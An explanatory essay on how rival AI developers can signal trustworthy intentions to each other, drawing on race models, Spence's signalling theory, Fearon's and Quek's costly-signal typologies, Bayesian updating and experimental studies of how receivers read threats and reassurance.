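# Costly and cheap signals in cooperation between competing AI developers

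## Why trust between rival AI developers matters

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. In the United States, the main ones are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI business xAI. They compete for the same customers, researchers and computer chips, but they also cooperate, sometimes publicly. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Elon Musk of SpaceX attended the same White House meeting, along with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

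AI developers cooperate in several ways. They sign voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Some delay a release, pause training or let outside inspectors in. Their leaders offer to slow down if rivals do the same. Several companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, and some have run safety tests on each other's models. Researchers at rival firms write papers together, and the firms issue joint statements. A developer may own shares in a rival or sell it computing power. Developers also lobby for and against safety laws, sometimes on the same side.

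Some of these acts may show that two companies trust each other, or may give them less reason to fight. Others would be just as likely from a company that hoped its rival would fail. The difference matters because a race between developers can make AI less safe.

### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

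A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The quantity e, called enmity, is how much worse the team rates a rival's safe success than its own. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would describe a team that prefers disaster to a rival's safe win.

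Enmity here refers to a company's payoffs, not to hatred. A company could have high enmity if coming second would ruin it, even if its staff were on excellent terms with a competitor's.

An illustrative example shows how enmity changes the choice of safety. Suppose the rival's safety is 0.9. Under option A, a developer also keeps its safety at 0.9 and wins with probability 0.5. Under option B, it cuts safety to 0.8 and wins with probability 0.6. Its expected payoff has two parts:

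(own chance of winning × own safety) + (rival's chance of winning × rival's safety × (1 − e))

At e = 0.8, option A yields 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54 and option B yields 0.48 + 0.072 = 0.552, so the developer cuts safety. It gains 0.012 by doing so and raises the overall chance of disaster from 10 to 16 percent. At e = 0.4, option A yields 0.72 and option B yields 0.696, so the developer does not cut safety. The two options yield the same at e = 2/3.

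In the full model, every team makes this choice at once. In one version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and capabilities are evenly distributed between 0 and some maximum µ. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n with n teams. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With five teams and µ = 1, the formula gives an 80 percent chance of disaster at e = 1, 60 percent at e = 0.5 and none at e = 0.2.

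So lower enmity makes the race safer, and Armstrong and colleagues listed some ways to lower it: building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. These are a lot like what frontier developers now do together. But enmity is an input to the model, so the mathematics doesn't show whether a shared project or a common statement of aims would reduce it, or by how much.

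Armstrong and colleagues found one argument against openness, which is that teams take the fewest risks when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. Once capabilities are public, a leader has reason to skimp on safety if a competitor is close behind, but not if its lead is comfortable. The result doesn't favor secrecy in every case, because when enmity is low and capability counts for little, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own strength. Armstrong and colleagues added that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

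### Enmity and trust

In the example above, the rival's safety was fixed at 0.9. A real developer has to guess it, and the guess depends on trust, which here means the developer's belief that the rival has low enmity and will keep its word.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, treated the race as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if all invested properly in safety, yet each expects to do better by cutting. They measured trust as p, the probability that one company assigns to the other cooperating. A company should cooperate when

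p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it alone defects and d if both defect. Trust is one of five factors in their account. The other four concern payoffs: cooperation gets easier when a and b are higher, and when c and d are lower. Enmity belongs among the payoffs, since, as Askell and colleagues noted, it raises the cost of losing the race to the other company.

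The illustrative example extends naturally to this case. If the rival cuts to 0.8 and the developer stays at 0.9, let the developer's chance of winning fall to 0.4. If both cut, it returns to 0.5. The developer's payoffs are then:

| Enmity | Both keep safety | Only the developer cuts | Only the rival cuts | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.552 | 0.456 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.624 | 0.552 | 0.56 |
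| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.696 | 0.648 | 0.64 |

At e = 0.4, the developer does not cut safety, whatever it expects its rival to do. At e = 0.8, it cuts safety regardless, although both companies would do better if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone does not solve it, because a developer that was certain its rival would not cut safety would take advantage by cutting its own.

At e = 0.6, the developer's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. It wants to keep safety if the rival does and to cut it if the rival cuts, and the inequality gives a tipping point of p = 4/7, or about 57 percent. The required trust rises quickly with enmity, from 28 percent at e = 0.55 to 89 percent at e = 0.65. The exact figures depend on the invented odds, but the pattern suggests that evidence of a rival's good intentions matters most between companies whose enmity is moderate. Where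 enmity is very high, the payoffs have to change before such evidence can help.

Askell and colleagues would probably call this too gloomy, because it treats the decision as a single choice when the companies will deal with each other again. Companies that interact repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish its absence, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and distrust grows in the same way. They therefore recommended joint research and selective openness about how developers build and run their systems. They did not ask companies to stop competing, since two developers can both keep to a safety standard and still compete on everything else. They assumed that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but conceded that it may not.

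*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the present companies. It warns that fierce competition may distort the costs and benefits of careful development, even among firms that have publicly promised it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. Because the participants were playing a stylised game, the results are little evidence of how often a company's board would do the same, but they are consistent with the idea that safety depends partly on what each side expects of the other.

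### Cooperation without trust

Rivals can also cooperate despite high enmity and no trust if the same outcome would hurt them both. The race model already includes such an outcome. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster gives every firm a payoff of 0, so it harms them all equally.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked how much restraint that interest alone could produce in two firms that care only about profit. In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and danger begins when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, even without goodwill. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint can be stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects. In a related result,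 *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when disaster risk is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. Hidden progress makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

The practical strength of this shared interest is disputed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three developers going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. Each developer bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds, and each wants the commercial prize for arriving first. Gan estimated that the contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk of catastrophe if racing at full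 speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and 44 percent if it carries a 25 percent risk. The 18-month and 75 percent figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not from measurements of real companies. If Gan is roughly right, developers who fear a common disaster will still race a good deal, and the prize that drives them is close to what Armstrong and colleagues called enmity.

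A shared interest between rival developers can look like friendship. On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies backed the US government's call for a faster move to newer standards, and both brought the migration of their own systems forward to the first half of 2027. Both need secure systems and gain if everyone else moves quickly, so even a developer that wished its rival only harm would have had good reason to sign. The statement may still reflect real trust between the people who drafted it.

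### What rivals can infer

A developer cannot observe a rival's enmity directly, so it has to infer it from what the rival does. Economists call this kind of hidden fact the rival's type. Here a friendly type has low enmity and a hostile type has high enmity. A signal is any act or statement from which others may infer the type, and its audience is the rivals, regulators, public, staff or investors whose beliefs it is meant to change.

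The same act can mean different things to different audiences. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) used the episode to introduce a model in which a truthful safety warning prompts defenders to act but also gives a competitor some evidence that the sender has pulled ahead. The competitor sometimes responds by speeding up. In Ding's model, the competitor cannot directly observe the sender's research progress, rather than its friendliness, but signals of friendliness face the same difficulty. Ding acknowledged that the public record is not enough to determine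 whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans, and a rival might read the same announcement as public spirit or as a boast.

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make and later abandon without losing anything. The White House accord signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia comes fairly close. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that carries out the audits has to pay for them, but signing costs almost nothing. A rival could learn from the signature whether the signer is hostile only if a hostile company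 would have found it too expensive to sign.

Cheap talk can be sincere. Fudenberg and Koh recount that when Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to slow down, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. Each may have meant it, but an executive who hoped only that the others would slow down first could have said the same thing.

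## How a cost makes a signal believable

Economists worked out how a costly act can reveal a hidden trait by thinking about job applicants. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Anyone can claim to be a good worker, so the employer looks at something that takes effort to acquire, such as education.

In the example, workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are worth 2. A worker can get any amount of education, y. Education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money, and it does not make anyone better at the job. The employer believes that anyone with at least y* of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and sets wages to match.

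Education beyond y* earns nothing extra, so every worker chooses either none or exactly y*. The less productive workers choose none if 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1. The more productive workers choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups completely, and the employer's experience then confirms its initial belief. At a threshold of 0.8, both groups would get the education and the employer would learn nothing from it. At 2.5, neither group would get it.

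The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants a rival to think it friendly. Its act separates the types if both of these hold:

- for a friendly sender, the value of being believed is greater than the cost of the act;
- for a hostile sender, the value of being believed is less than the cost of the act.

If both types gain more than they pay, both will act and the signal pools.

A signal's believability depends on how much its cost differs between friendly and hostile developers, so an expensive act can be a useless signal. Suppose being believed is worth $500 million to either type. If delaying a release costs either type $400 million, both will delay, and if it costs $600 million, neither will, so a rival can't tell them apart in either case. Now suppose the developer can open its safety records to a rival's auditors. This would cost a friendly developer $50 million in staff time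 and leaked know-how, but a hostile one has been cutting corners and would lose $700 million when the auditors found out. Only the friendly developer lets them in, at an eighth of the cost of the $400 million delay.

Spence called this difference in costs the critical assumption, because without it everyone responds to the wage offer in the same way. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argued that a signal between states has to be costly only for a hypothetical dishonest sender and need not cost an honest one anything.

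Costly signals can also be wasteful. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no new information, but the productive workers pay more to reach it. They may even do worse than if nobody had signaled. If 40 percent of workers are less productive and the employer pays everyone the average, each gets 1.6 without signaling. With a threshold of 1.1, the productive workers net 1.45 and the others get 1.

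### How far an act should move a belief

Real acts rarely sort senders so cleanly. Some friendly developers will decide that an act is too expensive, and some hostile ones will do it anyway. A rival therefore needs to ask how many times likelier the act is from a friendly sender than from a hostile one, which is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

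odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is friendly, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The rival signs a general statement in favor of safety. If a friendly company would sign 95 percent of the time and a hostile one 90 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1.06. The odds rise to 0.45, and the estimated chance that the rival is friendly rises to 31 percent. If the rival instead does something that a friendly company would do 40 percent of the time and a hostile one 5 percent of the time, the ratio is 8. The odds then rise to 3.43 and the estimated chance to 77 percent.

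| Illustrative act | Probability if friendly | Probability if hostile | Belief if the rival does it | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.95 | 0.90 | 31% | 18% |
| Rare | 0.40 | 0.05 | 77% | 21% |

The rare act is far better evidence of friendliness than the common act, even though most friendly companies would not do it. The common act is more informative when a company refuses to do it, because nearly every company signs and a hostile one is twice as likely as a friendly one to refuse.

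In the earlier race example, a developer with enmity of 0.6 needed to be about 57 percent confident that its rival would keep to safe practice before doing so itself. If friendly rivals keep to it and hostile ones don't, the signed statement leaves the developer's confidence well below that level, while the rare act raises it above. It would take 39 independent statements to change the developer's belief as much as one rare act, and the statements would hardly be independent, since one communications department could arrange them all.

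The probabilities are the weak part of this arithmetic because they are judgments. Someone who thinks a hostile company would do the rare act with probability 0.20 rather than 0.05 should end up at 46 percent, not 77. People who disagree about what a rival's announcement means may be disagreeing about what a hostile company would be willing to do.

### Four ways of paying

Political scientists adopted the idea to explain how governments convince each other that they mean what they say. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public threat or commitment, because a domestic audience will punish them if they don't follow through. They can also sink costs by doing something expensive immediately, such as mobilizing troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, where no one gains by changing course, leaders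 never bluff with either kind of signal.

Tying hands changes what the sender will later want to do by raising the cost of one option. A sunk cost can't be recovered whatever the sender chooses later, so it can only reveal what the sender already wanted. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, called the first commitment and the second signaling.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that this pair is incomplete. A sender may incur the cost now or later, and its size may or may not depend on how the sender behaves afterwards, which makes four combinations.

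| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example from an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking costs | Now | No | It holds back a finished model for two months and loses the sales |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | It promises customers a refund if it releases a model untested |
| Installment costs | Later | No | It signs a contract to pay outside inspectors for five years |
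| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | It deposits money with a third party, to be returned if it passes an agreed audit |

Quek illustrated installment costs with an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but guarding and staffing it costs money every year. If the sender can stop paying, the installments are only as believable as its promise to continue, and it may have to tie its hands to make that promise believable. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost. A government pays for them in advance and gets some of the value back if it goes to war, so building them makes its threat to fight more credible. President Kennedy's shelter program during the Berlin crisis of 1961 was unlikely to affect any battle over the city, but it made war somewhat less damaging for the United States.

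CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the same four categories to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, long-running verification as installment costs, and spending on more interpretable models as reducible costs. It also classed licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs. Although a government that introduces such requirements may well signal something about itself, a developer that obeys them signals little, since a hostile developer has to pay the same fees.

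Most real acts combine several mechanisms. Mobilizing troops costs money, improves the chance of winning and creates an audience that expects something to happen. A developer that announces a six-month delay gives up sales and also stakes its reputation on the date. It helps to analyze these effects separately, because lost sales and a damaged reputation may each affect a friendly company and a hostile one differently.

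### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. He used "signals" to mean statements and acts whose meaning depends on an understanding between the parties, and a liar can produce these as easily as an honest sender can. Indices are behavior that observers believe is tied to the actor's real abilities or intentions, which makes it hard to fake. Such behavior can serve as evidence even when the actor is not trying to convey anything.

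Spence took the terms "signal" and "index" from Jervis but changed their meanings. In Spence's usage, an index is a characteristic that a person cannot change, such as age, and a signal is one that a person can change at some cost. Education is therefore a signal in Spence's sense, although it functions much like an index in Jervis's. Below, "index" means behavior that is hard to fake.

Likely indices of a frontier developer's intentions include how it divides its computing power between safety work and new capabilities, whom it promotes, and how it treats employees who object to a release. If a developer calls for an industry slowdown and doubles its order for chips in the same month, the order is better evidence of its plans than what it said. The order isn't conclusive, because a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown might still prepare in case nobody else agreed.

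Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argued that companies cannot choose which of their visible acts others treat as evidence. She used "signal" more broadly than Jervis, for any observable output that carries information about a company, and asked how hard each would be to fake. She also raised the problem of gaming. An index may stop being hard to fake once everyone knows that others are watching it. For example, if rivals start to judge a developer by the share of computing power it spends on safety, a hostile developer can relabel some of its ordinary research as safety work.

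Rosenstock warned against treating every misleading signal as deception, because signals often differ from what the sender intended and some senders intend nothing by them. So calling a rival's safety pledge weak evidence means only that a company acting in bad faith might have made the same pledge, not that the rival is acting in bad faith.

### Goodwill and resolve

Much of the theory about states concerns resolve, meaning a willingness to fight. A developer that wants to lower tension with a rival has to show goodwill instead. Political scientists call this reassurance, and it is usually harder than showing resolve.

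Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy actors can use costly signals to reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory.

The payoffs in the earlier race example show how such a risk can separate friendly developers from hostile ones. The developer with enmity of 0.6 is the friendly one here, because it prefers both companies keeping to safe practice over cutting corners alone. The developer with enmity of 0.8 is hostile, because it has the opposite preference. Suppose that the payoffs apply afresh to each model release and add up. Suppose also that both companies are cutting safety when one of them stops, without waiting for the other.

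While the rival keeps cutting corners, restraint lowers a friendly developer's payoff by 0.56 − 0.552 = 0.008 per release and a hostile one's by 0.48 − 0.456 = 0.024. The hostile developer loses more because restraint lets the rival win more often, and it minds those wins more. Suppose the rival is eventually convinced and keeps to safe practice for one release. A friendly developer does the same and gains 0.63 − 0.56 = 0.07, while a hostile one takes advantage and gains 0.552 − 0.48 = 0.072. For that gain, the friendly developer would hold out for up to eight releases and the hostile one for no more than three, so restraint lasting four to eight releases shows that a developer is friendly.

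The hostile developer gains slightly more from being believed than the friendly one does, but the signal works because restraint costs the hostile developer three times as much. If taking advantage were worth three times as much to the hostile developer, it would keep up its restraint for nine releases, longer than a friendly developer would, and no length of restraint would distinguish the two.

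In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) studied an extreme case of this problem, in which the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten its adversaries' survival and wants to persuade them that it would not use it that way. The sender is trying to prove restraint, rather than resolve as in Fearon's games. An adversary sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c. If the adversary does not attack, the United States gets its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploitation is worth V to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one.

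Suppose the government can signal restraint by sinking a cost, m. A restrained government wants only to avoid the war, so it will accept a cost of up to c, the cost of the war. An aggressive government would also gain V from exploiting its advantage, so it will accept up to c + V. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason. A dishonest sender may have more to gain from reassurance than an honest one, whereas the honest sender usually has the advantage with threats, because a state that cares about a territory will accept a higher cost to keep it than a bluffer will.

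This proof assumes that the signal costs both types the same. It rules out burning money as a way to show goodwill, but not acts that cost a hostile sender more, like the restraint in the race example. Even those acts could fail if V is large enough to outweigh the difference in cost.

When the government ties its hands, it loses m only if it exploits its advantage. An aggressive government will still make the promise, because even keeping it would be better than a war, so the adversary learns nothing about American intentions from it. But if m is at least as large as V, both types of government will keep the promise, and the adversary is safer because the payoffs have changed.

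Patell and Guest found that tied hands could separate the types only under narrow conditions. The aggressive government would have to prefer war now to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it feared that its adversary would catch up, and the penalty would have to be at least V + c. Reducible costs can also separate the types only if the aggressive government has this preference, but even without it, a cost of at least V would lead both types to hold back. Their example is housing many American AI chips in a country outside US control. The United States could use the chips remotely as long as it kept its word, and would lose them if it didn't. But powerful AI might make it so rich that it would not miss the chips, or strong enough to take them back.

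Intentions can also change after the signal. If there is a chance p that a restrained government turns aggressive before it gets its advantage, the adversary will hold back only if p is no more than the harm from war divided by the harm from being exploited. If exploitation would be 20 times as bad as war, the adversary will accept at most a 5 percent chance. Patell and Guest stressed that all this describes the hardest case. An adversary that doubts whether the United States will ever gain such an advantage needs much less reassurance.

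Yoder identified further obstacles that arise when less is at stake. When power is shifting, a rising state has good reason to behave well while others can still hold it back, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s, American observers could not infer much from China's cooperation, because a China with hostile aims would also have wanted to avoid containment while its economy grew. Similarly, an AI developer that needs its rivals' goodwill this year may not need it next year, especially if its AI is speeding up its research.

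Another obstacle is that strong signals of goodwill often hurt honest senders. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbor is more exposed to the others, and a developer that pauses to reassure one competitor falls behind the rest. In terms of the likelihood ratio, this lowers the chance that a friendly company will send the signal. Friendly companies then stick to weaker signals, which hostile ones can copy.

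Cheap and useful measures have the opposite weakness, in that actors with no intention of cooperating may adopt them too. Yoder observed that when defensive weapons are the most efficient kind, many states with hostile aims will also buy them. Safety research that also improves a product has much the same problem. Patell and Guest noted that getting models to follow their written specifications is already in a developer's interest, so money spent on this may show little about restraint.

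It can also be hard to tell which issue an act is about. In the late 19th century, the United States quarreled with Britain over matters in the Western Hemisphere that Britain did not consider vital, while their aims on broader questions were largely compatible. Developers can be in the reverse position. A company might share security findings with a rival because it cares about security, and still badly want to beat that rival to more powerful AI. Its cooperation is good evidence of its aims on security but much weaker evidence of its aims in the race. States that openly bargain over several issues have reason to be honest about which matters most to them, because they want concessions there. A hostile state trying to reassure others would rather keep its priorities vague.

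The receiver's own behavior affects how much it can learn. In the model in *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity*, a receiver that closely matches each friendly or unfriendly act gives hostile senders a strong reason to cooperate, so it gets more cooperation but can infer less from it. This complicates the earlier advice from Askell and colleagues that developers should build trust by rewarding each other's cooperation. Yoder mentioned that a worried state could instead keep up some limited opposition whatever the other state does, so that a hostile state has less to gain by pretending to be friendly.

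### From states to companies

The separating condition, Bayes' rule and the problem of changing intentions apply to companies as well as states. A developer's board can dismiss its chief executive, or new investors can push for faster releases, and an earlier signal is then poor evidence of the developer's current intentions.

A company that fails to reassure a rival usually faces a much milder penalty than a state does, because companies do not start preventive wars. A distrustful developer can speed up its own research, hire away a competitor's staff or lobby against it. These responses hurt the competitor, which gives it some reason to signal goodwill. But in Patell and Guest's model, a restrained sender will not accept a cost greater than the harm it hopes to avoid, so friendly developers should be willing to accept smaller costs to earn each other's trust than states facing war would.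 Both a cheap signal and the absence of a costly one are therefore weak evidence of whether a company is friendly or hostile.

Companies also have tools that states mostly lack. They can sign contracts that a court will enforce, deposit money with a third party, or give a regulator the power to inspect them. These arrangements can make a broken promise expensive even if the public never hears about it. But competition law may limit what rivals can agree to. CSET cautioned that commercial actors may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments. A company answers to investors, customers and staff rather than voters, and its investors may not mind if it breaks a promise to a competitor.

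Rosenstock pointed out that costly signals can be incompatible with competitive success. If the friendliest developers lose business by signaling and hostile ones don't, the market could gradually drive out the companies that the signals were meant to identify.

The employer in Spence's model has a great advantage over a frontier developer because it hires many people and later finds out how good they are. If education stopped predicting performance, the employer would notice and change its wage offers. Spence deliberately chose a market with many applicants, who appeared too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Frontier developers are few and deal with each other constantly, so reputation can partly replace costs in making their signals believable. But a developer has few past cases from which to learn which acts correlate with friendliness, and the most important case, a rival with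 a decisive lead, may happen only once.

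## How people read costly signals in experiments

A costly signal works only if the receiver infers that a different kind of sender would not have sent it. Real cases are a poor test of whether receivers do this, because they nearly always learn other things about the sender at the same time. Political scientists have therefore run experiments, mostly about conflicts between states, in which they vary the cost of a signal and hold everything else fixed.

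### The gap between senders and receivers

Quek (2016) ran three controlled experiments on sunk costs in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*. Quek randomly assigned senders high or low resolve. A sender could back up a threat by paying a cost it could not recover, and the receiver then chose whether to give way. Senders with high resolve paid more often, much as the theory predicts. But receivers were about as likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid.

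Some of these experiments were games with real incentives, played online by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and in a laboratory by a sample from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A costly threat had a cost of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, which in theory was enough to separate resolved senders from unresolved ones. When the threat was free, 51 percent of the online receivers and 56 percent of those in the laboratory gave way, although a receiver who followed the theory would have resisted.

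Receivers gave free threats too much credit and costly ones too little. One likely reason is that the receiver has the harder task. A sender only has to decide whether a threat is worth the price, while a receiver has to work out whether it would have been worth the price to a sender with different aims.

A developer that expects this kind of discounting has less reason to make a sincere gesture. In the earlier example, being believed was worth $500 million, so a gesture that costs a friendly developer $200 million makes sense only if it has more than a 40 percent chance of convincing the rival. If a press release would convince the rival just as well, the developer has no reason to spend more.

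### Small costs and large ones

Quek later tested all four ways of paying, in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The text described one type of cost and put its size at 0, 2 or 10, where 0 meant costless and 10 meant extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

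| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost raised the rating by 0.85 points compared with a threat that carried no cost, and tied hands raised it by 0.46. The rating was 0.35 points higher for installments, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Quek suggested that people may discount costs that come later. Only reducible costs, which X would recover by carrying out its threat, made a clear difference even when they were low.

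For the other three types, the rating was slightly lower with a cost of 2 than with no cost. These drops could also be due to chance, but they fit Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may suggest the sender is unwilling to send a bigger one. The participants knew that X could have paid up to 10.

The 2016 games also used a cost of 2, so their disappointing result may apply to small costs rather than to all sunk costs. Even so, the result is a problem for the theory, under which a cost of 2 should have been enough in those games. People may respond more to how expensive an act looks than to whether a dishonest sender would also do it. If rival developers do the same, they may be impressed by a $400 million delay that a hostile company would also accept, and dismiss a $50 million audit that a hostile company could never risk.

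Comparisons between the types of cost in the table need caution. At a cost of 0, all four descriptions mean the same thing, since X pays nothing whatever it does, yet the average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, apparently because of the wording. For every type except reducible costs, the highest cost changed the average rating by less than this 1.34-point spread. Ratings for reducible costs rose the most, partly because they started lowest, and at a cost of 10 they were almost the same as those for tied hands.

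With that caution, reducible costs look promising for developers. Even a modest deposit that a developer gets back after passing an audit might make a promise of restraint somewhat more credible, if people treat such a promise as they treated X's threat of war.

### Whether leaders read signals the same way

Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, gave written scenarios about threats to members of the Israeli Knesset and to the public. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a threat seem more credible to both groups, which supports the theory more than the 2016 games did. But the politicians differed considerably in how much they believed the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy, rather than their military or political experience, explained these differences.

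If executives are like the participants in these experiments, long experience in the industry won't make them agree about what a competitor's gesture means. A chief executive who sees the market as a fight for survival and a head of research who used to work at the rival may interpret the same announcement in opposite ways, and the sender may not know whose interpretation will prevail.

With a tied-hands signal, the receiver must also recognize that the sender would be punished at home for breaking its word. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this directly with 1,404 American adults in October 2025. Participants read that a foreign country objected to a US military base in a neighboring state. In one version, the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In the other, the leader made no threat and did nothing.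 Participants thought the leader's own people would be less approving after the empty threat, by 28.6 percentage points. The difference was about the same whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship.

This suggests that outsiders can see when a public statement has tied a leader's hands, but it is weaker evidence that they draw the right conclusion about intentions. Before learning the outcome, participants thought an attack was about 22 points more likely if the leader of a democracy had threatened one, and about 24 points more likely if the leader of a dictatorship had. But Takei and colleagues compared a threat with silence, not a costly threat with a cheap one, so some of that increase may come from the words alone.

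The historical record gives less support to tied-hands signals. As Takei and colleagues note, historians have found little sign that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave much thought to the political damage President Kennedy would suffer at home for backing down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He seems to have given more thought to US preparations for military action. Quek recounts that shortly before Khrushchev proposed a settlement, he received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had been ordered to get ready for casualties. The same intelligence included a heightened alert for US forces and a journalist's leak that an intervention was close, so nobody can say how much the hospital order contributed to his decision.

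### Why conciliatory acts are harder to believe

All the experiments described so far involved threats. The results for reassurance are worse.

*Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public, compared how people read hostile and friendly moves by another state. Mobilizing a small part of its army convinced respondents that the state was hostile, but withdrawing even a large part did not convince them that it wanted better relations. Some of this caution is reasonable, since withdrawn troops can return and a developer that has paused training can resume it. But it also means that one aggressive act can undo several generous ones. If a company delays a model by two months and then hires away a rival's best researchers, the hiring will probably affect the rival's view of the company more than the delay.

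How a receiver interprets a friendly act also depends on its existing opinion of the sender. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. Costly signals changed minds most among the people who needed reassurance least, and so pushed opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attributed this to motivated skepticism, the habit of accepting evidence that fits one's beliefs and finding fault with evidence that doesn't.

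Bayes' rule shows why this matters to a sender. Suppose two companies watch a competitor open its safety records. The first thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the competitor is friendly, and the second thinks there is a 20 percent chance. If both treat the act as eight times as likely from a friendly company as from an unfriendly one, their estimates rise to 92 and 67 percent, and the gap narrows from 40 points to about 26. Both estimates are now above the 57 percent at which a developer with moderate enmity keeps to safe practice in the earlier race example.

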